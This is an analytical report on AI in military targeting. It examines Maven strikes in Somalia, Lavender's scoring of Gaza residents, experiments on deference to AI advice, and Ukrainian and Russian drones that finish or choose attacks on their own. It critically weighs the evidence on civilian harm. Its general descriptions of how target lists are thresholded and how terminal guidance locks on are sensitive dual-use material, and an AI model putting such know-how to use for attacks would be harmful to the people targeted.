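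Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of harmful strikes also rose, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to a little over one in five (about 32 of 153), but this rise could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this wide would still appear roughly a quarter to a third of the time.

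A larger difficulty is that the rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. Trump's administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Trump ordered 219 strikes in his first term, compared with 48 in Barack Obama's eight years, according to The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*.

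A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes, because the same 153 strikes and 79 civilian deaths could have occurred whether Maven saved lives or added deaths. If the looser rules alone would have led to 153 strikes with 0.6 civilian deaths each, or about 92 deaths, then Maven saved about 13 lives. If the rules alone would have led to 100 strikes with 0.45 deaths each, or 45 deaths, then Maven added 34.

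Comparing deaths per strike could hide some of Maven's effect, even though it would seem to remove the effect of the faster tempo. Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. If it did, it caused some of the extra strikes, and a per-strike comparison does not attribute the deaths from those strikes to Maven. Maven and the new rules could also have reinforced each other, since finding more targets matters more when officers can approve more of them.

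A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same country and months, under the same rules. Even that comparison could mislead if commanders used Maven mainly for difficult targets. Another test would examine a country where the rules changed but Maven did not arrive. Iraq and Syria do not qualify, because Maven reached them in the same month as Somalia.

Shabibi accepts much of this, acknowledging that other factors contributed and that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The investigation's headline in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the order of events but could lead readers to infer that AI caused the rise. The investigation's more careful claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is better supported. If Maven had made strikes much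 more precise, deaths per strike should have fallen unless something else pushed them up. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no data.

### The school in Minab

During the war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The school was beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Pentagon announced an investigation, according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. The report includes no findings from the investigation and does not establish how the school came under attack or whether AI played a part in the decision.

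Maven's wide use in the campaign does not fill this gap. Stanley said American forces used it for strike missions across the whole battle space, so planners may well have used it to handle a target in Minab. But software can display a target on a map without having chosen it. The building might have been listed as part of the base in an entry that nobody had updated. An image-recognition program might have labelled it military. Planners might have aimed at the base and missed, or known about the school and misjudged the danger to the children.

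AI would be a direct cause only in the second case, though it may have contributed in the others, for instance if a program had ranked an out-of-date target highly. To find out, investigators would need to know who or what first listed the building, when somebody last checked it, and what the person who approved the strike saw on screen.

Several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped that more AI might prevent some targeting mistakes. A program could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This simple check ought to catch a school beside a naval base. If it flagged one target in 50, staff in the Iran campaign would have had about seven to examine each day, which seems manageable. The check would fail where the public map was wrong or missing, and staff who reviewed only flagged targets might become careless about the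 rest.

### "A human is always in the loop"

The Pentagon says people make every targeting decision. An official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Stanley has promised to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. But in April 2026 the department revised its targeting doctrine to allow for future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them.

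The official's statement may well describe Maven accurately. The platform is a decision-support system, and no account of it in these cases describes software launching a weapon by itself. But the software influences every earlier step of the decision, drawing attention to one car rather than another and ranking one weapon above the rest. People give final approval to every target, but if "select" means picking out the few objects that a commander will consider, software already does some of the selecting.

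People may also see less of the evidence behind a recommendation. According to Tom's Hardware, Whitworth said that Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence in June 2026, with no human involved in producing or distributing it. An officer who approves a strike based on such a report may be the first person to question it. Checking it properly would mean going back to the original video or radio message, and a busy staff may not have time.

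The Pentagon could make its position easier to test by publishing how long approvals take and how often someone rejects a recommendation. It probably has these records, since detections, nominations and approvals now pass through one platform, and it could release the figures without naming targets. A rejection rate close to zero would not prove that officers were approving targets blindly, because analysts may have removed the bad ones earlier. But together with results from exercises that include deliberately planted errors, the figures would give outsiders some idea of whether the officer who approves a strike is checking the software's work.

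## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza, and experiments on human review of AI advice

*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli publication +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call, is based on anonymous testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and had worked with AI that generated targets. They described approving strikes almost without checking the software's work. The Israeli military denies much of what they said.

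### From a score to a list

The officers worked with two decision-support systems. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes as targets buildings that the army says militants operate from. It generated targets "almost automatically", according to an earlier +972 report summarised by The Conversation. Lavender scores people. An analyst can sometimes check what a building is for by watching who goes in and out, but membership of an armed group is harder to see, so Lavender infers it from surveillance records on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.

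Lavender's developers gave the program data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The program identified features these people shared and looked for them in everyone else. It gave almost every person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists features that such a program could use, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

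To turn the scores into a list, somebody sets a threshold and the program marks everyone above it. Suppose a man in Gaza loses his phone in an air raid, moves in with a cousin, and joins a neighbourhood WhatsApp group about water deliveries that includes a militant. He now resembles the militants in several ways, and the program scores him at 74. He is not on the list when the threshold is 80, but an officer can add him by lowering it to 70, even though nobody has learned anything new about him.

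A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said staff lowered the threshold on days when they ran out of targets, because they were under constant pressure to find more. He said the list's length changed with the threshold and peaked at 37,000 people. At lower settings the program marked police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had included civil defence workers labelled as "Hamas operatives", which would have made the program more likely to mark other civilians with similar habits.

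### The allegations and the denials

Lavender began as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. According to the officers, the army then approved sweeping use of the list and in effect asked them to treat each name on it as an order, without having to check the underlying intelligence. Before bombing the home of a junior suspect, they only had to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted an officer when the man entered his family's house.

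| Allegation | Who made it | The Israeli military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four officers | Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on each target | B., though others also described a minimal check | Analysts must examine every target independently |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two officers | Commanders weigh military advantage and civilian harm for each strike |
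| The army used only unguided bombs on junior militants marked by Lavender | Three officers | Staff choose a suitable weapon for each target, and a clear majority of the munitions were precision-guided |

The Israeli military's replies come mostly from its statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military does not deny that Lavender exists. UPI (2024) reported that in April 2024 a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended its use for collecting and analysing information.

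One officer told +972 Magazine that guided bombs were expensive and in short supply, so the army didn't want to "waste" them on unimportant people. Another said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. If these accounts are accurate, the army put saving guided bombs ahead of the precaution of using a more accurate weapon.

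A fixed limit on civilian deaths is also hard to reconcile with proportionality, which requires a judgement about each attack. The limit could serve as a ceiling if officers still weighed each attack below it. The military says they do, but one officer said that in practice nobody did. There was no military advantage to weigh against any civilian deaths when the program had marked a man by mistake.

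Most of these claims come from anonymous sources. The best-supported one is that the military had software for scoring people. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that found dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. He said that staff ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with the military's statement that it has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, unless he was describing a different system or the military had stopped using it.

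The claim about seconds of review is less certain. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment* that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, and think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. On that view, the commanders who set the threshold bear more of the responsibility for mistakes than hurried officers do. The accounts partly overlap, since +972 Magazine's sources also said the army had knowingly accepted an error rate.

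United Nations figures for the first month of the war show that 6,120 of the dead, more than half, came from 1,340 families. The figures fit the claim that the army bombed people at home, but they cannot show which strikes began with Lavender. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, and accepts that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

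### One per cent of a million people

The officers' error rate of 10 per cent is the share of marked people who were not militants. On a list of 37,000, that would be 3,700 people. This differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of all civilians whom a program marks by mistake. Because civilians greatly outnumber militants, even a tiny false-positive rate can make civilians a large share of the list.

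Suppose a program scores a million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters and 970,000 are civilians. The numbers and thresholds are invented.

| Threshold | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Total marked | Share who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18,000 (60%) | 1,940 (0.2%) | 19,940 | 10% |
| 80 | 24,000 (80%) | 9,700 (1%) | 33,700 | 29% |
| 70 | 27,000 (90%) | 29,100 (3%) | 56,100 | 52% |

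In general, if *b* is the share of fighters in the population, *d* the share of fighters whom the program marks and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of wrong names on the list is:

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*]

At a threshold of 80, the program correctly classifies 99 per cent of civilians, yet more than a quarter of the people on its list are civilians. An officer who lowered the threshold to 70 to get more targets would add 22,400 names, 19,400 of them civilians. As with Patriot's false missiles, the share of wrong names also rises when real targets are rarer. If there were 15,000 fighters instead of 30,000, civilians would make up 45 per cent of the list at a threshold of 80.

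A hand check of several hundred names is a reasonable way to measure the error rate. If 90 per cent of 300 names are correct, the true figure probably lies between 87 and 93 per cent. But the result holds only for the threshold used for the sample. If staff tested the program at a threshold of 90 and then lowered it to 70, they would still be quoting an error rate of 10 per cent when more than half the names were wrong. The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine says the check was for "affiliation with Hamas", which is looser than membership of its military wing.

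Confirming that the target is a man would help only a little. If half of the 9,700 civilians marked at a threshold of 80 were women and the check removed them all, 4,850 civilians would remain, or 17 per cent of the list. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes involved militants who had given their phones to a son, a brother or some other man. In those cases the officer would hear a male voice, as expected, and approve the strike.

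### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people defer to a machine's advice. In the first of two experiments, 135 participants, mostly students, took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

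The robot disagreed with the participant in half the rounds, whatever the right answer was, so its opinion carried no information. Participants did not know this, though the robot had told them that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed, they changed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second experiment, with 423 American adults online, they changed it 67 per cent of the time and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than chance. In the other half of the rounds, the robot agreed and people almost always kept their answers, so accuracy over the whole task fell by about half as much, roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

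Overtrust is a fair word for this, but the participants were not foolish. They had a shaky memory of a picture, rated their own confidence at about 55 out of 100, and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Someone in that position may sensibly defer to a partner who seems competent. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real military identification, and they want tests with soldiers. It is mildly reassuring that participants were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round.

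### Cadets, officers and the public

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a different task (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

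People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with some knowledge and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is plausible, but some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both test questions about AI correctly, so there is also little data at the top of the scale.

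Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

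The cadets did better, and their training may be one reason. They had also scored 77 per cent during practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who were close to guessing and so had more reason to take advice. The adjustment should remove some of that difference, but it cannot account for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became part of everyday life.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they treat as evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust good advice because it comes from a machine. The figure is probably inflated, because it seems to count cadets as rejecting the advice even when they identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept their answer. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, roughly the number of easier rounds in which they received any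 AI advice, and the advice would have contradicted them in only about half of those.

The study closest to real targeting had similar results. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces its abstract. The researchers had 2,015 Israeli military personnel use a replica of a targeting system. They found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and little support for fears of automation bias. When the software explained its recommendations, participants distrusted it less and considered its advice more carefully. The abstract doesn't give figures for how often participants were wrong. Refusing a recommended strike because many civilians would die may be a sound legal judgement about proportionality, even if the software has identified the target correctly.

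The trust people report in a survey can also differ from how they act when reviewing AI advice. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. He measured their attitudes but did not test whether they would catch a bad target.

The later military studies conflict with Holbrook and colleagues' findings on how readily people defer, but this does not refute the officers' account of Gaza. Participants in the experiments were free to reject the AI's advice. If the army really told its officers to treat Lavender's output as an order, they were following a rule, which a test of their personal trust in machines would not have detected. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that an army's procedures can cause errors even if its staff have no automation bias.

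### People make mistakes without software

In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the information under extreme stress. Patriot crews made the opposite mistake in 2003 by trusting a wrong classification. A rule that always favours the person's judgement would have helped the Patriot crews but done harm on the Vincennes.

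B. gave a similar reason for relying on Lavender, telling +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do distort judgement, and people also misread intelligence when they are calm. If analysts working by hand had been wrong about 15 per cent of the names they selected, a program that was wrong about 10 per cent would have had a lower error rate per name.

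As with the strikes in Somalia, the total number of errors matters as well as the rate. Analysts who produced 500 names with a 15 per cent error rate would wrongly mark 75 people, while a program that produced 37,000 names with a 10 per cent error rate would wrongly mark 3,700. Comparing error rates is enough only if the army would have pursued the same 37,000 people without the program. According to +972 Magazine, it could not have, because in earlier wars officers went through a long process to confirm each target and bombed only senior commanders at home. The army first decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank, and then needed software to find them.

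More precise weapons would not remove such errors. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre notes that precision is not the same as distinction, which means telling combatants from civilians. A guided bomb that hits the intended house still kills the wrong man if the militant gave away the phone used to locate him.

### Designing the check

The army might have had enough time to review the names. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 names would have taken 100 analysts about 46 eight-hour shifts each. That would have slowed the bombing, which is a real military disadvantage, but striking these men at home was less urgent than stopping a missile in flight. Even an hour might be too little to establish that someone belongs to an armed group.

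Review time helps only if the reviewer has evidence that the program did not use. In the invented example with a threshold of 80, suppose reviewers use separate sources, such as an informant or video of the man's movements, and reject 80 per cent of the wrongly marked civilians but also 10 per cent of the fighters. The list would fall to 21,600 fighters and 1,940 civilians, so civilians would make up 8 per cent of it instead of 29 per cent.

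Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in AI advice about healthy meals. These measures may not be enough in a strike cell, because participants in Holbrook's own experiments chose an answer before getting the robot's advice and still changed it most of the time when the robot disagreed.

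Information about the program's reliability seems more promising. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. An army could show reviewers the error rate at the current threshold beside every name. Explanations helped in the Israeli study, although Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

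Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more errors of automation bias with a program that was always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This supports Hawley's point about Patriot crews. Supervisors could test reviewers by planting errors, as the Air Force could in DASH, provided that nobody can order a strike on the planted names.

Some protections, such as a limit on civilian deaths, don't depend on the reviewer's alertness. B. said that when the army cut the permitted number of deaths from 15 to five, attacks became really difficult, because officers could not bomb a house while the whole family was at home. If his account is right, the lower limit saved lives without any improvement in the software or the officers' judgement. The army later raised the limit again.

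Reviewers also need the right to refuse a name, and a refused name should stay off the list until somebody finds new evidence. Suppose instead that a rejected name goes back into the queue, and two more officers each have an even chance of approving it. The man then has a 75 per cent chance of becoming a target. Commanders should not judge officers by how many names they approve.

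## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without an operator

A person can call off a strike only while the weapon can still receive the order, and in Ukraine it often can't. Pilots steer many of the small attack drones there by radio, using live video from the drone, and both armies jam the radio signals. A drone that loses its signal in the final dive usually misses.

In 2025 a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone found signs of a Russian drone crew in abandoned warehouses at Borysivka, a village near the border, according to VTC News' Vietnamese account, *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*. Two pilots attacked with ordinary explosive drones, but both crashed when jamming cut their links. A third pilot, Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a drone that can finish an attack by itself. After Lipa's navigator compared the video with a digital map and confirmed which building to hit, Lipa flicked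 a switch to hand control to the drone. The Bumblebee lost its link near the ground but kept the building in view, hit an outer wall and exploded. It is unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone, though Lipa expected the crew to move.

### How terminal guidance works

The Bumblebee hit the building using terminal guidance. The equipment can be a small module with a camera and a chip that technicians attach to an ordinary drone, according to a speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the video. The software stores what the target looks like, finds the same pattern in each new frame and steers the drone towards it, all without a radio link. The TFL-1, a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, fits several types of drone, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*,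 a Bulgarian summary of a Business Insider report.

Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that the software steers the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. At 90 kilometres an hour, that takes 4 to 40 seconds. If the link to the operator has failed, nobody can stop the drone during that time, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

Drones can also lose their links without being jammed. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that the Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal and sometimes loses the connection in a steep dive. Instead of relying on software, some pilots control their drones through a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam, but the drone has to carry the whole cable.

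Russia and Ukraine both use terminal guidance in several drone models, according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, The New York Times, 2026). Because a person has chosen the target and the pilot gives up only the chance to change that decision, such a drone resembles a homing missile more than an autonomous weapon.

### Hit rates

The most quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, who wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation in the final approach raised drones' success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, 100 drones would hit 15 targets without autonomous navigation and 75 with it. It would be worth buying as long as it made a drone less than five times as expensive.

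Bondar used to advise the Ukrainian government, which was planning to buy far more of these drones. That doesn't make her figures wrong, but they are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial. Crews may save guided drones for targets they can see clearly, which would make the software look more effective than it is. The advantage should also be smaller where jamming is weak. A successful attack may achieve little, as at Borysivka, where the Bumblebee hit its target but may have hurt nobody.

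Bondar estimated that about 10,000 Ukrainian drones, or 0.5 per cent, had such guidance, though she cautioned that there might be many more. She estimated that the armed forces wanted it on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025. The percentages imply roughly two million drones both before and after the change, and on Bondar's figures their average hit rate would triple, from about 15 to 45 per cent. That is well short of the twelve-fold increase in killing power that Breaking Defense (2025) calculated.

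Later reporting casts some doubt on the plan or on the figures. VTC News wrote after the end of 2025 that drones under full human control still caused most casualties. If guided drones really hit five times as often, they would cause half of all hits once they made up one drone in six. So either far fewer than half the drones had guidance, or guidance helped less than Bondar estimated. (Crews may also have used guided drones mainly against vehicles, which would affect the count of casualties.)

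### Points for drones

A unit that hits more targets receives more drones. Under Army of Drones Bonus, a scheme the government launched in 2025 and modelled on video games, units earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or incapacitate and each weapon or vehicle they destroy, according to Khomenko's *Ukraine Launches Point-Based Rewards for Drone Operators*. They must support each claim with at least two videos, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Since August 2025 they have been able to spend the points on Brave1 Market, a government website with more than 150 models of equipment. The first order took six days to reach the front, according to Digital State UA's official page *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*.

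The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* claims that more than 400 units ordered equipment worth 33 billion hryvnias in less than a year. These figures measure the scheme's popularity, not whether the drones went where they were most useful. UNITED24 Media quoted Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, as saying that the points add to central supply and don't replace it.

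Suppose a northern and a southern unit start with 100 drones each. Central supply gives each unit 50 more every month, and each verified hit earns a unit enough points to get another three. The northern unit faces heavy jamming and hits with 10 per cent of its drones, while the southern unit hits with 30 per cent. Both use all their drones every month.

| Month | Drones in the north | Hits in the north | Drones in the south | Hits in the south |
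|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 140 | 42 |
| 3 | 74 | 7 | 176 | 53 |

In the third month the units score 60 hits with 250 drones, compared with the 50 they would have scored if they had shared the drones equally. This gain is the best argument for the scheme, which also gives crews a reason to film their attacks honestly and choose models that work. But the northern unit now has less than half as many drones as the southern one, and the enemy may be jamming the north because an attack is coming there. The northern unit would benefit most from terminal guidance, yet it has the fewest points to buy it.

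The government can steer units by changing how many points they earn. It plans to base points on the range of the strike, because it wants to cut Russian supply lines and destroy Russian drone crews in 2026, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*. At first only confirmed drone strikes earned points, so a crew that found a target for somebody else earned none. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine later added reconnaissance, and then snipers and air defence. Some valuable work is still hard to confirm on film, such as keeping a road open or deciding that a truck is probably civilian and leaving it alone.

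The head of the agency that designed the points scheme told The Philadelphia Inquirer, "The more you destroy, the more you receive." That incentive is troubling when a soldier is already wounded, because if a death earns more than an injury, a crew gains by striking him again. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, which Russia and Ukraine have both joined, forbids attacking people who clearly intend to surrender, or whose wounds have left them unable to defend themselves, provided they neither fight nor try to escape. The tariff published in 2025 gives about ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one, which rewards crews for accepting a surrender. But a drone crew may have nobody near enough to take a wounded man prisoner, so the ministry could also cancel points for unlawful strikes. The videos that units submit for scoring would help to identify such strikes, if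 somebody also reviews them for that purpose.

### Drones that search for their own targets

Some drones go beyond terminal guidance and are autonomous weapon systems. An operator sets the area to search and the types of object to look for, and the software chooses which object to attack. Such weapons were rare or nonexistent in early 2025. Bondar's CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets by themselves. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, described Russia and Ukraine as adding limited AI functions to new models.

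In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 in which ten drones cut their radio links and searched for targets in what he called "Terminator mode". Crews then sent piloted drones to the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's summary of an Ars Technica report, *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*. The autonomous drones had no link for sending video, and both armies were fighting hard for the town, so the soldiers may have died some other way. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the claim. The government has not confirmed the test, and a Ukrainian commander said that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems.

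Gerald Mako writes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. This is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian defence ministry's publicity, quoted by Dnes.bg, for a drone that "identifies the target" and steers itself to the strike.

Accounts of the Hornet also conflict. Nick Brown, of the defence intelligence company Janes, said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, calls these drones semi-autonomous, and Dnes.bg reports that people still largely choose the targets. It may be that an operator marks a truck over Starlink on one mission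 and the software chooses the target on another. If so, we can't tell from the drone's model whether a person chose the target.

Fedorov, who had since served as defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine's armed forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody had reported deaths from them by late August, according to *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report by the Russian news site Meduza.

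### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence that Russia uses such drones comes mainly from one attack. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed it to fly to that station, and that its software was meant to choose the exact target there, probably the propane tanks. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

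The investigators found no antennas on the drones in this and similar attacks, and the group of about six that included the fatal one sent no radio signals. This is strong evidence that nobody was steering. But a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either, so this is little evidence of whether a person chose the target. Each drone also carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. It is powerful enough to recognise objects, but the drones also used it to navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures.

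The computer's contents are better evidence. Russia had not encrypted them, and Ukrainian experts say the code listed the types of target that the drone would recognise and attack. No one outside Ukraine appears to have confirmed this. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. Ukrainian officials have an interest in publicising a Russian atrocity, though they also had physical wreckage to show. The drone could probably choose its own target. If Russia encrypts the computers in future drones, investigators may not be able to tell whether those drones can do the same.

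The drone killed three people because of a navigation error and never reached the tanks, so the deaths do not show the software choosing the wrong object. People had also chosen the petrol station as the target. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it is serving the military in some way, and a pilot with a perfect radio link could have attacked the same place. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has tested such drones in the city since May against petrol stations and military recruitment centres.

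International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence had described an earlier Russian drone of this kind, the V2U, which uses the same Nvidia computer as the Zaporizhzhia drones and, according to the agency, selects its own targets.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Several news organisations had reported a possible first attack by an autonomous drone five years earlier. Their source was the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a report to the Security Council. In March 2020 forces of the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. Paragraph 63 of the letter, which ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces, describes drones pursuing Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys.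 One was the Kargu-2, a small explosive drone made by the Turkish company STM.

The panel attributed the attacks to "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" and other loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target. The "or" makes it unclear which weapons attacked whom. The panel also wrote that the drones "remotely engaged" the troops, which suggests that an operator was involved.

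The panel's report added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator. This describes what the weapons could do, and it would also fit terminal guidance, since the Bumblebee had no connection either when it hit the warehouse. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that investigators found the remains of a Kargu-2, but these prove only that the drone was there. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) points out that it is also unclear whether anyone died in the attack, though the panel implied it. Data from the drone's computer, or testimony from the crew who launched it, might settle the matter. Without them, the report shows only that an autonomous attack on people was possible in 2020.

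### Safer pilots, and the people on the ground

Drone pilots have become prime targets, as the attack at Borysivka illustrates. Terminal guidance solves much of the jamming problem but does little for pilots' safety, because they still have to fly the drone most of the way. A drone that searches for targets by itself protects them better, since it can take off and fly without anyone transmitting. It also lets a few people launch many drones, which matters to Ukraine because its army is smaller than Russia's. A rule that allowed terminal guidance but restricted searching drones would therefore preserve most of the benefit under jamming. It would give up some of the protection for pilots and the ability to hit moving trucks far behind the front without a link.

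The risk of hitting the wrong target depends partly on how long ago a person last checked the target. With terminal guidance, this is usually less than a minute. A drone that flies 200 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour arrives two hours after launch, and by then a convoy may have left and a bus may have taken its place. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert warns that an error on such a long flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians, and he expects operators to remain necessary for some time. The operator can reduce the risk by setting a small search area and an expiry time, but a small area is less useful against moving vehicles.

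Supporters reply that the alternatives can be worse. Some experts told Kramer that armies should have to put AI in their weapons, because a drone that checks its target before striking is safer than an unguided shell. A jammed drone can also crash into a house with its warhead. The comparison with shelling is fair if the drone replaces shelling of the same road and its software can turn the drone away when it detects a bus. As with the names on Lavender's list, the comparison fails if the army would not otherwise have attacked.

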